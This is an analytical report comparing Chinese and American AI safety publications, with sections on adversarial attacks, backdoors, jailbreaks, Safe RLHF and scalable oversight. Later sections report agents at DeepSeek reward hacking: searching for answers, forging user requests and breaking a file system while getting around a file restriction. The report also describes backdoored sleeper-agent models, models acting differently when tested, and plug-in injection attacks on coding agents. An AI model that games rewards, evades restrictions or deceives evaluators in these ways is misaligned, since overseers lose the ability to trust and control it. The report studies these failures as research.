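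Coverage of recent years is probably even lower. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) investigated why China's output in OpenAlex seems to reach the American level in 2011 and then fall steeply until 2016. They traced the pattern to CNKI, which supplied 60–70% of China's records from 2003 to 2011, 35% in 2014 and almost none by 2016. Without the CNKI papers, the rise and fall disappears. They had first suspected that OpenAlex had mistakenly placed foreign institutions in China, but the 50 largest institutions that had vanished from the data by 2016 were all Chinese. Most AI safety research was published after the CNKI records had nearly disappeared.

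A commercial database would not fill the gap. Zheng and colleagues found that since 2016 OpenAlex has shown almost the same English-language output for China as Web of Science and Scopus, the two main commercial databases. OpenAlex covers far more open-access journals worldwide, though. Of 62,701 such journals, 34,217 were in OpenAlex, 7,351 in Scopus and 6,157 in Web of Science (Maddi, Maisonobe and Boukacem-Zeghmouri, 2024, *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals*). Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for arXiv, but authors upload their own papers there and nearly all write in English.

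CSET's *Counting AI Research* explains that CSET added CNKI to its corpus to get a broader view of Chinese work. ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to such sources, and ETO advises particular caution with its figures on Chinese organisations. Charts that reuse the data have the same gap, as Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) acknowledges.

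The missing journals probably matter more than the Almanac's English-only rule, because many Chinese journals print an English title and abstract, which are enough for ETO's classifier. *生成式人工智能系统的安全风险评估框架构建研究* (Li, Qi and Fang, 2025), which proposes a way to assess the risks of generative AI, is one example. Its text is in Chinese, but a database that held the paper could easily label it as English. OpenAlex labelled 92% of the Chinese-journal articles in Zhang and colleagues' study as English, although its labelling has since improved.

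A Chinese paper indexed in OpenAlex may still not be counted in China's total. Only 68% of the Chinese-journal articles in OpenAlex include any text on author affiliations, and OpenAlex had matched only 44% to an institution.

### What the Chinese-language papers are about

No published study seems to count AI safety papers in Chinese and report what share is technical. The nearest substitutes are keyword maps of related subjects. *基于CiteSpace的人工智能伦理风险研究进展*, which covers research from 2014 to 2024 on the ethical risks of AI, compares papers in CNKI with papers in Web of Science. The Chinese work concentrates on ethics in education and on governance, while the international work concentrates on medical ethics, mental health and applications. *基于CiteSpace的国内生成式人工智能研究可视化分析* (2025) maps 486 core-journal papers on generative AI and sorts the topics into basic technology, practical uses and the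 governance of risks. Neither study treats alignment, robustness or interpretability as separate topics.

A search for AI *anquan*, the word for both safety and security, would also return papers that are not technical safety research. *生成式人工智能的科技安全风险与防范* (Sun and Bao, 2024) comes from a law school. It covers risks such as foreign dominance of technology, algorithmic discrimination and intellectual property infringement, and its remedies include legislation and corporate compliance. *科技脱钩下中国生成式AI 安全风险识别与应对* (Li and Wang, 2026) covers the security risks that China's generative AI faces as the country's technology sector separates from America's. Wang works at Shanghai AI Laboratory, so even a search limited to well-known safety institutions would find such papers.

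Some of the missing work is closer to the technical field. Gao Wen, director of the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper in the *Chinese Journal of Engineering Science* on technical countermeasures to the risks of artificial general intelligence. *亦正亦邪大模型* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a special issue of the *Journal of Computer Research and Development* on large models and safety. Still, Toner and Acharya found no additional research clusters using Chinese keywords in a corpus that included CNKI, although the field has grown enormously since.

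### Why the leading technical work is in English

The top AI conferences publish in English, and Chinese universities reward researchers for publishing in them. The China Computer Federation, the national professional body, ranks international conferences and journals, and many universities use its list in hiring and promotion. NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI are in its top class. Daniel Zhang of Stanford HAI told Tech Monitor that China's huge output of conference papers reflects a concerted state effort, including many years of government incentives. By the end of 2021, China had produced almost a third of the world's AI conference papers.

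Publishing in English also has practical advantages because the field moves fast. A new jailbreak may work for only a few months, and an English preprint lets researchers everywhere test it within days.

The shift to English is visible at the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities under China's industry ministry that work closely with the military. CSET counted their AI publications in CNKI and in a mostly English-language corpus. In 2018, that corpus had more of them than CNKI for the first time, with 3,802 publications against 3,781. But the security forces themselves still published 93% of their AI research in Chinese.

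Government policy also moves some work back into Chinese journals. In February 2020 the science ministry said that when institutions judge researchers by a few representative papers, at least a third of those papers should, in principle, come from domestic journals. Peking University's list of core journals is one of seven prominent lists that Chinese institutions use for evaluation. The computer federation also grades Chinese-language journals, and the journal that published the special issue on large models is in its class A. A safety researcher in China can therefore benefit from publishing in both languages. But the ministry's rule lets most of a researcher's representative papers appear abroad, and it counts English-language journals published in China as domestic, so it may have moved few safety papers out of the databases.

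### Institute reports, standards and secret research

Some Chinese safety work never becomes a journal article in any language. For example, CAICT, a government research institute, published a 40-page report in November 2025. English-language readers know of it mainly because Jeffrey Ding translated it for ChinAI.

The report summarises CAICT's tests of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk as high for two models, medium for nine, low for three and "controllable" for one. In a separate test with the company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories. Another Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it. The report also describes a flaw that Peking University researchers found in R1, which could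 not stop reasoning when they asked about the distance between two paths in a tree, a concept from computer science.

English databases omit a finding by CAICT, a government-linked institute, that 11 of 15 Chinese models posed a medium or high risk. But the report would be hard to use as research even in translation. CAICT anonymised most of its results, so readers can't tell which model's rate of harmful output tripled, or whether it rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. The report's "sensitive" content may also include political speech, which has little to do with technical safety. A database that did include the report would count its 15 model evaluations as one item in China's total.

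Even specialists struggle to keep track of CAICT's output. Ding had earlier concluded that the institute's safety tests had narrowed to little more than hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. He corrected himself after finding detailed tests of coding models that he had missed. Foreign research reaches CAICT more easily; another CAICT report from 2025 cites a German centre's working paper on jailbreaks.

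Publication counts also leave out technical work in standards documents. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of government-linked Chinese institutions, describes a standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, for testing the output of generative AI. An early draft mentioned deception by AI systems and help with biological weapons as long-term risks, but the first draft of the national version left them out. Scholarly databases also do not index the messaging platform WeChat, where CAICT announced the first results of its safety benchmark.

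Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much safety research it keeps secret. CSET looked for AI publications from the Strategic Support Force and the Equipment Development Department, two military bodies that analysts consider central to the army's AI efforts, and found only a few from 2010 to 2020, nearly all in CNKI. Either the two bodies do little research, or they publish it under other names or not at all.

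### What goes uncounted in the West

American and British safety researchers often publish outside journals and arXiv too. Anthropic puts much of its interpretability research on its own website. Independent researchers post experiments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Developers release system cards, long documents on a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. A few of these publications reach the databases when their authors also upload them to arXiv, but most do not.

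Companies in both countries post many of their technical reports on arXiv, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was among the most-cited AI publications of 2023. But ETO's classifier relies mainly on titles and abstracts, so it would probably not classify a report as safety research if only one chapter covered safety tests.

Companies' internal research is probably the largest category of uncounted work. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, companies accounted for 16.5% of American AI publications in 2023 and 8% of Chinese ones, and many industrial laboratories now publish less often or in less detail. If companies in both countries withhold the same share of their work, the American count loses about twice as large a proportion of its total as the Chinese count. Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer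 disclose their training code or the size of their models and datasets, which makes their safety claims harder to check.

### The net effect on the comparison

ETO's Almanac lists 5,057 more safety articles from the United States than from China for 2019–2024. China would match the US total if its researchers had published about three uncounted safety papers for every four that ETO counts. Three rough estimates range from below that ratio to above it. All three assume that safety makes up 1.5% of China's uncounted AI research, the same share as in its counted research.

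| Basis of the estimate | Uncounted Chinese safety papers | Chinese total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 167,000 AI journal articles in CNKI | 2,500 | 9,300 | United States ahead, 1.3:1 |
| Tsinghua's ratio of CNKI papers to ETO papers | 4,500 | 11,300 | About level |
| The Seven Sons' ratio in 2018 | 6,700 | 13,500 | China ahead, 1.1:1 |

The middle estimate compares the more than 1,600 AI publications that CSET found for Tsinghua in CNKI in 2020 with the roughly 2,400 a year that ETO's figures imply. CSET's keyword search was broader than ETO's classifier, so the estimate is probably too high. The Seven Sons' ratio is probably also too high, because these universities were already moving towards English. East View's figure is undated and CNKI keeps growing, so the first estimate could be too low, but the figure also includes articles from before 2019.

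Much of the Chinese-language work also seems to be about law and governance. If, say, a third of the 4,500 papers in the middle estimate were technical, China's total would rise to about 8,300 and the American lead would be 1.4:1. Adding American web publications would widen that lead again. ETO's figures therefore probably understate China's share of technical research, but by less than they understate its share of all safety publications.

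For research on the most capable models, the databases probably understate American work relative to Chinese work. Chinese researchers have good reasons to publish their best technical work in English, where the databases can index it. American companies have commercial reasons to keep some of their work private, and they can publish the rest on their own websites instead of in a journal or at a conference.

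## Research on adversarial attacks, backdoors and jailbreaks

China publishes about one and a half times as many articles on deliberate attacks on AI systems as the United States, although it publishes far fewer on AI safety as a whole. This partly supports the frequent claim that Chinese safety research concentrates on robustness, especially on such attacks. But attacks make up a slightly smaller share of AI research in China than in the United States. They stand out in Chinese safety work mainly because Chinese researchers publish comparatively little on other safety topics.

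### How a small change fools a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail. In an early experiment that Toner and Acharya describe, a classifier confidently labelled pictures of a school bus and a fluffy white dog as "ostrich" after changes that people could not see. Researchers usually set a limit on the size of the change. If x is the original image, δ the change, ε the limit and f the model, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

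f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For photographs, a common limit lets each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, move by at most 8.

Such small changes can matter because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a simple model takes the brightness of 10,000 pixels, each between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. It labels an image "dog" if the score is positive, and one photograph scores 2. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.03 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, to −1, and the model no longer labels the photograph "dog".

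The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on the most harmful changes they can find. In mathematical terms this is a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, y for the correct label and L for the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part looks for the change that hurts the model most, and the outer part adjusts the model to make that worst case less bad. Suppose a developer has to choose between two models, and only two changes to a photograph are possible:

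| | Loss, original photo | Loss, change 1 | Loss, change 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours model A because it does better on the original image, while adversarial training favours model B because it does better on the worst altered version. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on normal images and takes much more computing. If the search for the worst change takes ten steps, each round of training needs roughly eleven times as much computing as an ordinary round.

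A backdoor attack happens earlier, during training. Like an adversarial example, a jailbreak works through the input of a trained model, but text has no obvious equivalent of the image limit that lets each pixel value change by at most 8 out of 255. Researchers therefore find it hard to define the worst case and mostly measure how often a given set of attacks succeeds. *Adversarial machine learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues for the American standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

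### Who publishes on attacks

The best count by country comes from ETO, which added a page on adversarial machine learning to its Almanac in 2026. The table compares adversarial machine learning with related topics for 2019–2024. The last two columns give each topic's share of the country's AI articles.

| Topic | China | United States | China ÷ US | Share of Chinese AI research | Share of American AI research |
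|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 459,932 | 261,681 | 1.8 | 100% | 100% |
| AI safety | 6,772 | 11,829 | 0.6 | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial machine learning | 8,984 | 6,064 | 1.5 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Computer vision | 201,008 | 62,601 | 3.2 | 44% | 24% |
| AI and cybersecurity | 10,367 | 9,444 | 1.1 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| AI and cyber defence | 2,852 | 2,370 | 1.2 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

China has published 27% of the world's articles on adversarial machine learning, and the United States 18%. China also leads among the 10% most cited articles, with 1,084 to the United States' 854. Nine of the ten organisations with the most articles are Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 545 and Tsinghua with 384. The other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

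Chinese safety research leans towards attacks in the sense that China publishes 133 articles on adversarial machine learning for every 100 on AI safety, while the United States publishes 51. Alibaba (100), Tencent (79) and Baidu (68) also have higher figures than IBM (50), Microsoft (43) and Amazon (26).

Chinese output on the topic grew by 105% between 2019 and 2024, while American output fell by 9%. Assuming steady rates of change, each country published a little over 1,000 articles in 2019, and by 2024 China published about 2,080 and the United States about 960. Over the same years, the topic's share of AI research stayed near 2% in China and fell from about 2.8% to 1.9% in the United States. Much of China's lead therefore came from American researchers moving to other subjects. In 2020, the United States still led clearly in Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters.

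A serious weakness of these counts is that they may include papers unrelated to attacks. China has 2,200 more articles on adversarial machine learning than on AI safety, so at least that many must fall outside the safety count, even though ETO's definition of safety includes robustness. According to its documentation, ETO trained a classifier to identify safety articles but assigns many other topics by comparing an article's text with Wikipedia articles. If it used the Wikipedia method here, the topic may include papers on generative adversarial networks, which create images by training two networks against each other and often have nothing to do with attacks. China's huge output in computer vision would then inflate its total. China's lead would disappear if a third of its articles, and none of the American ones, were misclassified. That seems unlikely, but a margin smaller than 1.5 to one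 is quite possible.

Counting every article on adversarial machine learning as safety research would reduce the American lead from 1.75:1 to between 1.1:1 and 1.5:1, but would not put China ahead. This assumes that the two topics overlap to the same degree in both countries.

Other lists are less useful for comparing countries. A running list at Waseda University in Japan, which uses a classifier trained on 13,697 earlier entries, has 226 papers on adversarial examples for August 2026, but it gives the authors' names without their employers. Alignment was the largest category in 2024 on Concordia AI's list of frontier papers, so the common description of Chinese safety research fits work on image classifiers and other small models better than work on frontier models.

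### Image classifiers and backdoors before 2025

Tsinghua's machine-learning group, led by Zhu Jun, became known in this field at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), where it won both attack contests and its filter won the defence contest. Attackers could not see inside the models they had to fool, so they had to prepare images on other models and hope that the same images would work on the hidden ones. Earlier step-by-step methods often found changes that fooled only the model used to prepare them. The group's winning attack, described in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2018), carries over part of the direction of each step into the next, which makes it less likely to exploit one model's quirks.

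*How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), by the group's researchers and colleagues at the company RealAI, reports that altered images led Bard to describe a picture wrongly 22% of the time. The same images fooled Microsoft's Bing Chat 26% of the time and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86% of the time. These errors are much less serious than dangerous advice, but they show that a weakness first studied in small classifiers also affects commercial chatbots, even when the attacker has no access to their internals.

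*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), by a team led from Xidian University, introduced an influential method for removing backdoors. The method briefly retrains a copy of the suspect model on a small set of clean images, then trains the original to focus on the same parts of each image as the copy does. Against six kinds of backdoor, it needed only 5% of the clean training data and reduced accuracy only slightly. It assumes that the defender has some data the attacker never touched, which a company that downloads a finished model from the internet may not have.

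By early 2024, this research had extended to AI agents. Researchers at Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI planted several forms of backdoor in agents that shop online or use software tools, with substantial success, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. A backdoor is worse in an agent than in a classifier because an agent can spend money or change files. An agent with a backdoor can also do something harmful during a task and still give its user a normal-looking answer.

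### Agents and multimodal models since 2025

Models that reason step by step about pictures and text were easier to jailbreak than simpler ones in *SafeMLRM*, a 2025 study by researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and two universities in Singapore, described in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The researchers tested five openly available reasoning models with unsafe questions and jailbreaks, and compared each with the model it was built from. The reasoning models were 37.44% more likely to fail. This figure could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If 40% of jailbreaks worked on the original model, a relative increase would mean that 55% worked on the reasoning model, while an increase in percentage points would mean 77%.

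Failures varied widely by subject, and vulnerability was up to 25 times higher on questions about illegal activity. In about 16% of the cases where a model's reasoning became unsafe, its final answer was still safe. This rate is too low to rely on, but it suggests that models can catch some of their own mistakes. The researchers released their test kit, so other teams can repeat the comparison on newer models. Doing so would be worthwhile because results from five open models from early 2025 are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

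Much of the danger to agents comes from material supplied by someone other than the user. *SkillJect*, one of the studies in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, tested coding agents with malicious plug-ins. The attacks succeeded 95% of the time across four language models, compared with 11% for a simpler attack. Robustness scores can therefore be misleading when testers try only obvious attacks, since a developer who ran just the simpler test would have concluded that the agents were fairly safe.

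Chinese teams also work on defences. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, published a method for resisting jailbreaks in January 2026. Shanghai AI Laboratory's AgentDoG, which monitors agents, comes in versions with four to eight billion parameters. Its developers report that it diagnoses the causes of unsafe behaviour better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are much larger general models.

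### Why attacks take up so much of Chinese safety research

China's strength in computer vision is the most obvious explanation for the size of its adversarial machine learning field, since research on adversarial examples began with images. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature* attributes more than a third of computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 to researchers at Chinese institutions, by far the most of any country. The share is 35% in newer figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory. Thousands of people already knew how to train image classifiers and could easily start attacking them. Vision explains the field's size better than a special interest in adversarial research does, since China publishes 4.5 articles on adversarial machine learning for every 100 on computer vision, compared with 9.7 in the United States.

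A strong cybersecurity tradition probably helps too. Wuhan University and Xidian University, both known for cybersecurity, are among the ten leading organisations for adversarial machine learning but not among the ten leading ones for AI. The tradition is harder to see in the wider statistics. China is only slightly ahead of the United States in ETO's count of articles on AI and cybersecurity, and these articles make up a smaller share of China's AI research than of US AI research. India leads both countries in ETO's narrower count for cyber defence, with 4,162 articles.

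The link with security is clearer in China's institutions. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a researcher who studies attacks can apply for either kind of project, including state grants for secure and trustworthy AI. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the vice-chairs of the national standards group on AI safety include officials from the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the police ministry and the state centre that evaluates information security. People with these backgrounds tend to think of safety as protection against an attacker. British and American institutes also treat attacks on models as a safety topic, so the overlap is not unique to China.

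Low computing needs explain less of the Chinese focus on attacks than they seem to. A student can attack a small image classifier on a single graphics card, whereas alignment training on a large model requires a cluster of expensive chips, which American export controls make harder to get in China. But if this were the main cause, companies with plenty of computing power should publish relatively less on attacks than universities do. Alibaba and Tencent, which run two of China's largest cloud businesses, publish more on attacks relative to safety than Tsinghua does. Adversarial training, a defense, also needs a lot of computing power, so the explanation applies mostly to research on attacks.

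Clear benchmarks plausibly attract researchers to adversarial attacks, but this is hard to test. It is easy to justify publishing a new attack that raises the success rate on a standard set of images from 60% to 70%, and Chinese universities reward conference papers. Researchers elsewhere face similar incentives. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had drawn attention away from related problems in the field as a whole.

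Chinese law gives companies another reason to study jailbreaks, because it holds them responsible for what their chatbots produce. Alibaba built one platform that simulates attacks on its models in realistic conditions and another that generates attacks automatically. Concordia AI's newsletter points out that Alibaba's 2025 safety report mostly covers compliance with Chinese rules and does not discuss catastrophic risks.

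Computer vision and the link with security probably explain most of the volume of this research. Its ratio to other safety research is lopsided because Chinese researchers moved into other safety topics later and to a lesser extent than American researchers, who did so in large numbers.

### Does this work help against loss of control?

Critics object that an AI system could escape human control without any attacker, for example if a model deceives its developers to finish a task. Progress on attacks may not reduce this risk. Concordia AI found in 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved, without a similar gain on loss of control.

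Some security specialists doubt that the research is realistic even for ordinary attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics rather than the mathematical methods in most papers. A spammer, for example, may keep misspelling a word until the filter lets it through. Several of these researchers worked at companies that defend such systems, including Meta and Norton, which gives their objection some weight.

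Defenders of the work can reply that an agent hijacked by an attacker is still out of its owner's control. Backdoored models also resemble one of the main worries about advanced AI, a model that behaves well in tests and badly once some condition is met. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic built such models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024) and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. A method that finds or erases unknown backdoors might also work on hidden goals that nobody planted, although researchers would have to show this. Finally, developers increasingly use one model to monitor another. If the monitored model tries to evade detection, the monitor has to withstand inputs which that model designed to fool it.

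This reply is convincing for research on backdoors, agents and monitors, but much less so for small changes to photographs, where the attacker has to obey a limit that no real opponent would respect. Waseda University's list for August 2026 includes papers on traffic signs and on models compressed to save memory, which matter for safe products but have little connection with loss of control. ETO does not divide China's 8,984 articles along these lines. Most of them probably belong to the older kind of research, because studies of agents began in earnest only around 2024, the last year ETO covers.

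## Research on alignment training and interpretability

Alignment was the most common research direction on Concordia AI's 2024 list of Chinese papers about frontier models. Few of the papers tried to explain how such models work internally. Chinese teams have since published much more on interpretability, and Chinese companies have begun to describe how their models cheat during training. Nobody seems to have counted the papers in either area by country, so a comparison with Western research must rely on older data and individual studies.

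The alignment papers in *The State of AI Safety in China* cover a range of problems. Fudan University developed an evolutionary method for getting AI agents to follow social norms. Microsoft Research Asia built a library of safety guidelines that a model receives along with the user's request. Several groups worked on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. The most influential method came from Peking University and addressed a basic weakness of RLHF.

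### How Safe RLHF works

In ordinary RLHF, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Each choice combines a judgement about helpfulness with one about harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so the rater has to decide which matters more. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) has raters judge helpfulness and harm separately.

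The raters first label each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The procedure comes from *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset by the same group. Raters agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

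The researchers use these ratings to train two models. The reward model gives each answer a score R for helpfulness, and the cost model gives it a score C for harm. Both learn from pairs of answers. For helpfulness, the predicted probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(y₁) − R(y₂)))

If two answers score 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. The cost model also learns from the safety labels to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative scores.

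The last step trains the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit:

maximise J_R(θ) = average of R(x, y)

subject to J_C(θ) = average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

Here θ stands for the chatbot's adjustable numbers, x for the question and y for the answer. The developer chooses d, and a higher value makes the limit stricter. If d is 1, for example, the average cost must be −1 or lower.

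Training methods for language models can't easily handle a separate limit, so the researchers turn it into a penalty. This gives the Lagrangian form of the problem:

min over θ of max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ) ]

The number λ works like a price on harm. Suppose the chatbot can give either of two answers:

| | Reward | Cost | Reward − λ × cost, if λ = 0.5 | Reward − λ × cost, if λ = 2 |
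|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Cautious answer | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 3 |

At a low price, training favours the detailed answer, and at a high price it favours the cautious one. The price changes during training. When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and pushes the chatbot towards safer answers. Once the chatbot meets the limit, λ falls again, which keeps it from becoming needlessly cautious. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that handle images, uses this update rule:

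ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α · λ(old) · J_C

The constant α controls how fast λ changes. With λ at 1, α at 0.1 and J_C at 0.5, λ rises by about 5% in one step.

The Peking University team also tested seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, as a simpler alternative to the adjustable weight. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the goals better but still did worse than the adjustable weight.

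### How well Safe RLHF performed

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of the method to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot based on a Meta model. Between rounds, they attacked the chatbot with questions and added those that exposed weaknesses to the next round. The share of answers that human raters flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

The chatbot also became more helpful. In human evaluations, the final version scored 364 points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. On the usual version of the scale, these gaps mean that judges would prefer the final version's answers about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. In a comparison run with a single overall preference, helpfulness also improved, but harmlessness improved much less.

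The fall in harmful answers is large partly because the original chatbot was so unsafe. A company that starts with a carefully trained model has much less to gain. The team also wrote or selected the test questions itself and tested only single exchanges, while many jailbreaks steer a model toward harmful answers over several messages.

The limit itself has a weakness because it applies to the average cost of the answers. If nine answers have a cost of −1 each and a tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, so with d at zero the chatbot meets the limit even though one answer in ten is very harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even this limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via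 Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another later method places a condition on the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

All these versions depend on a cost model to identify harmful answers. The one Dai and colleagues used for their overall evaluation classified 86% of test answers correctly, so a chatbot could learn to produce harmful answers that the cost model misses. The low rate of harmful answers in the human ratings suggests that this was not a major problem in the experiment, but a more capable chatbot might be better at finding such answers.

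### What Chinese researchers mean by alignment

Peking University also led *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which defines alignment very broadly, with four goals: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. "Forward alignment" means training a system to meet these goals, and "backward alignment" means testing the trained system and governing its use. The test results then guide the next round of training, much as the attacks between rounds did in Safe RLHF. A count based on this definition would include much of the work on adversarial attacks and nearly all interpretability research.

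Other Chinese researchers use the word "alignment" much more narrowly. In *OpenEval*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested 14 Chinese language models and treated alignment and safety as separate subjects. Their seven alignment datasets cover bias, profanity, sexism and illegal content. They used "safety" to mean dangers such as power-seeking. They found no Chinese test for these, so they had GPT-3.5 translate an English one from Anthropic.

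The companies' private models scored worse on alignment than the open models but were better at mathematics and school subjects. Two older and weaker models did well on safety. Liu and colleagues suggest that some undesirable tendencies may become stronger as models improve. Multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of this, because a weaker model may choose the safe option without understanding the question.

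Some value alignment research deals with specifically Chinese norms. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark tests for values such as harmony as well as ordinary harmlessness. Chinese rules also influence what companies train for. According to *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), national standards that took effect in November 2025 list 31 risks, including violations of "core socialist values", and call for at least 200 fine-tuning examples for each. The standards are officially voluntary, but companies have to submit safety documents when they register a chatbot. A paper on meeting these requirements could count as alignment research even if it dealt mostly with political content.

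### Supervising models that people cannot check

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge directly. In early 2025, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu proposed having people judge critiques instead of answers. Suppose one model writes a long proof, a second writes an objection to step 12, and a third writes a reply explaining that the objection misreads the step. A person who cannot check the whole proof may still be able to decide whether the objection is correct.

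In the researchers' experiments, people often judged a critique of a critique more easily and accurately than the original answer, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). AI models at the time struggled to critique their own work this way, so the method looked more useful for human supervisors than for automated supervision, though models have improved a great deal since.

Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy combined two ideas from OpenAI, debate and weak-to-strong generalisation. In debate, two strong models argue before a weaker judge. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. The researchers found that access to a debate helped the weak model give better feedback.

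A team that included Yang Yaodong, who also worked on Safe RLHF, has tried to train models not to deceive. The model checks its reasoning for signs of deception as it works through a problem, and the result of this check becomes part of its reward. *AI Safety in China #21* reports that deceptive behaviour fell by 43.8% on the team's own benchmark. One risk of this method is that a model rewarded for reporting honest reasoning may learn to write reasoning that only looks honest.

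Research at Fudan University found that models sometimes behave more safely when they recognise that they are being tested, and that more capable models do so more often. A fall in deception on a benchmark could therefore be partly due to models getting better at recognising the benchmark.

### Reward hacking at DeepSeek and Xiaomi

An AI agent is reward hacking when it earns its reward without doing the task as intended. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might find the answer key and copy it. Chinese companies have started to report such cases from their own training, which outside researchers can rarely observe.

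DeepSeek can run more than 380,000 isolated computing environments at once to train and test its agents. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that agents searched system records for leftover answers, tried to forge user requests, and looked online for existing solutions. After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down.

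DeepSeek now limits which files, internal channels and network services an agent can reach. Huang and colleagues say these controls address only part of the problem. Their experiments measure speed and memory use, so they don't show how much cheating the controls prevented.

When early versions of its MiMo model showed a tendency to cheat, researchers at the phone maker Xiaomi turned these cases into training examples. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), they also had a "hack agent" search the training environments for loopholes, and fixed the environments until it found no more.

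Some loopholes may have remained. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) report in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released publicly had leaks in their logs of code changes. CMLKevin and Sun run a Chinese AI safety community and want to audit such environments for companies, so they have a reason to stress the problem. The released environments may also differ from the ones Xiaomi used in training. But if they are the same, the hack agent missed a common and fairly simple kind of leak.

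Western research on the subject includes broader work on how cheating develops. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. This supports DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's attempts to close loopholes in advance, because catching a cheat afterwards may be too late if other agents have already seen it.

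Paper counts probably miss this work, as they miss the safety chapters in other company reports. The abstract of DeepSeek's report mentions reward hacking only while describing a large computing system, so a classifier would almost certainly label the report as computer engineering.

### Interpretability since 2024

In early 2024, only a few Chinese groups were studying the internals of large models. Researchers at Peking University were studying how models represent people's beliefs. Concordia AI also highlighted a Hong Kong team, led by Ma Yi, that was designing a language-model architecture to be fully explainable with mathematics.

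Large models are hard to interpret because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal language and pictures of cats. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these meanings. It describes the model's activity h at one point as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with most of the f values equal to zero

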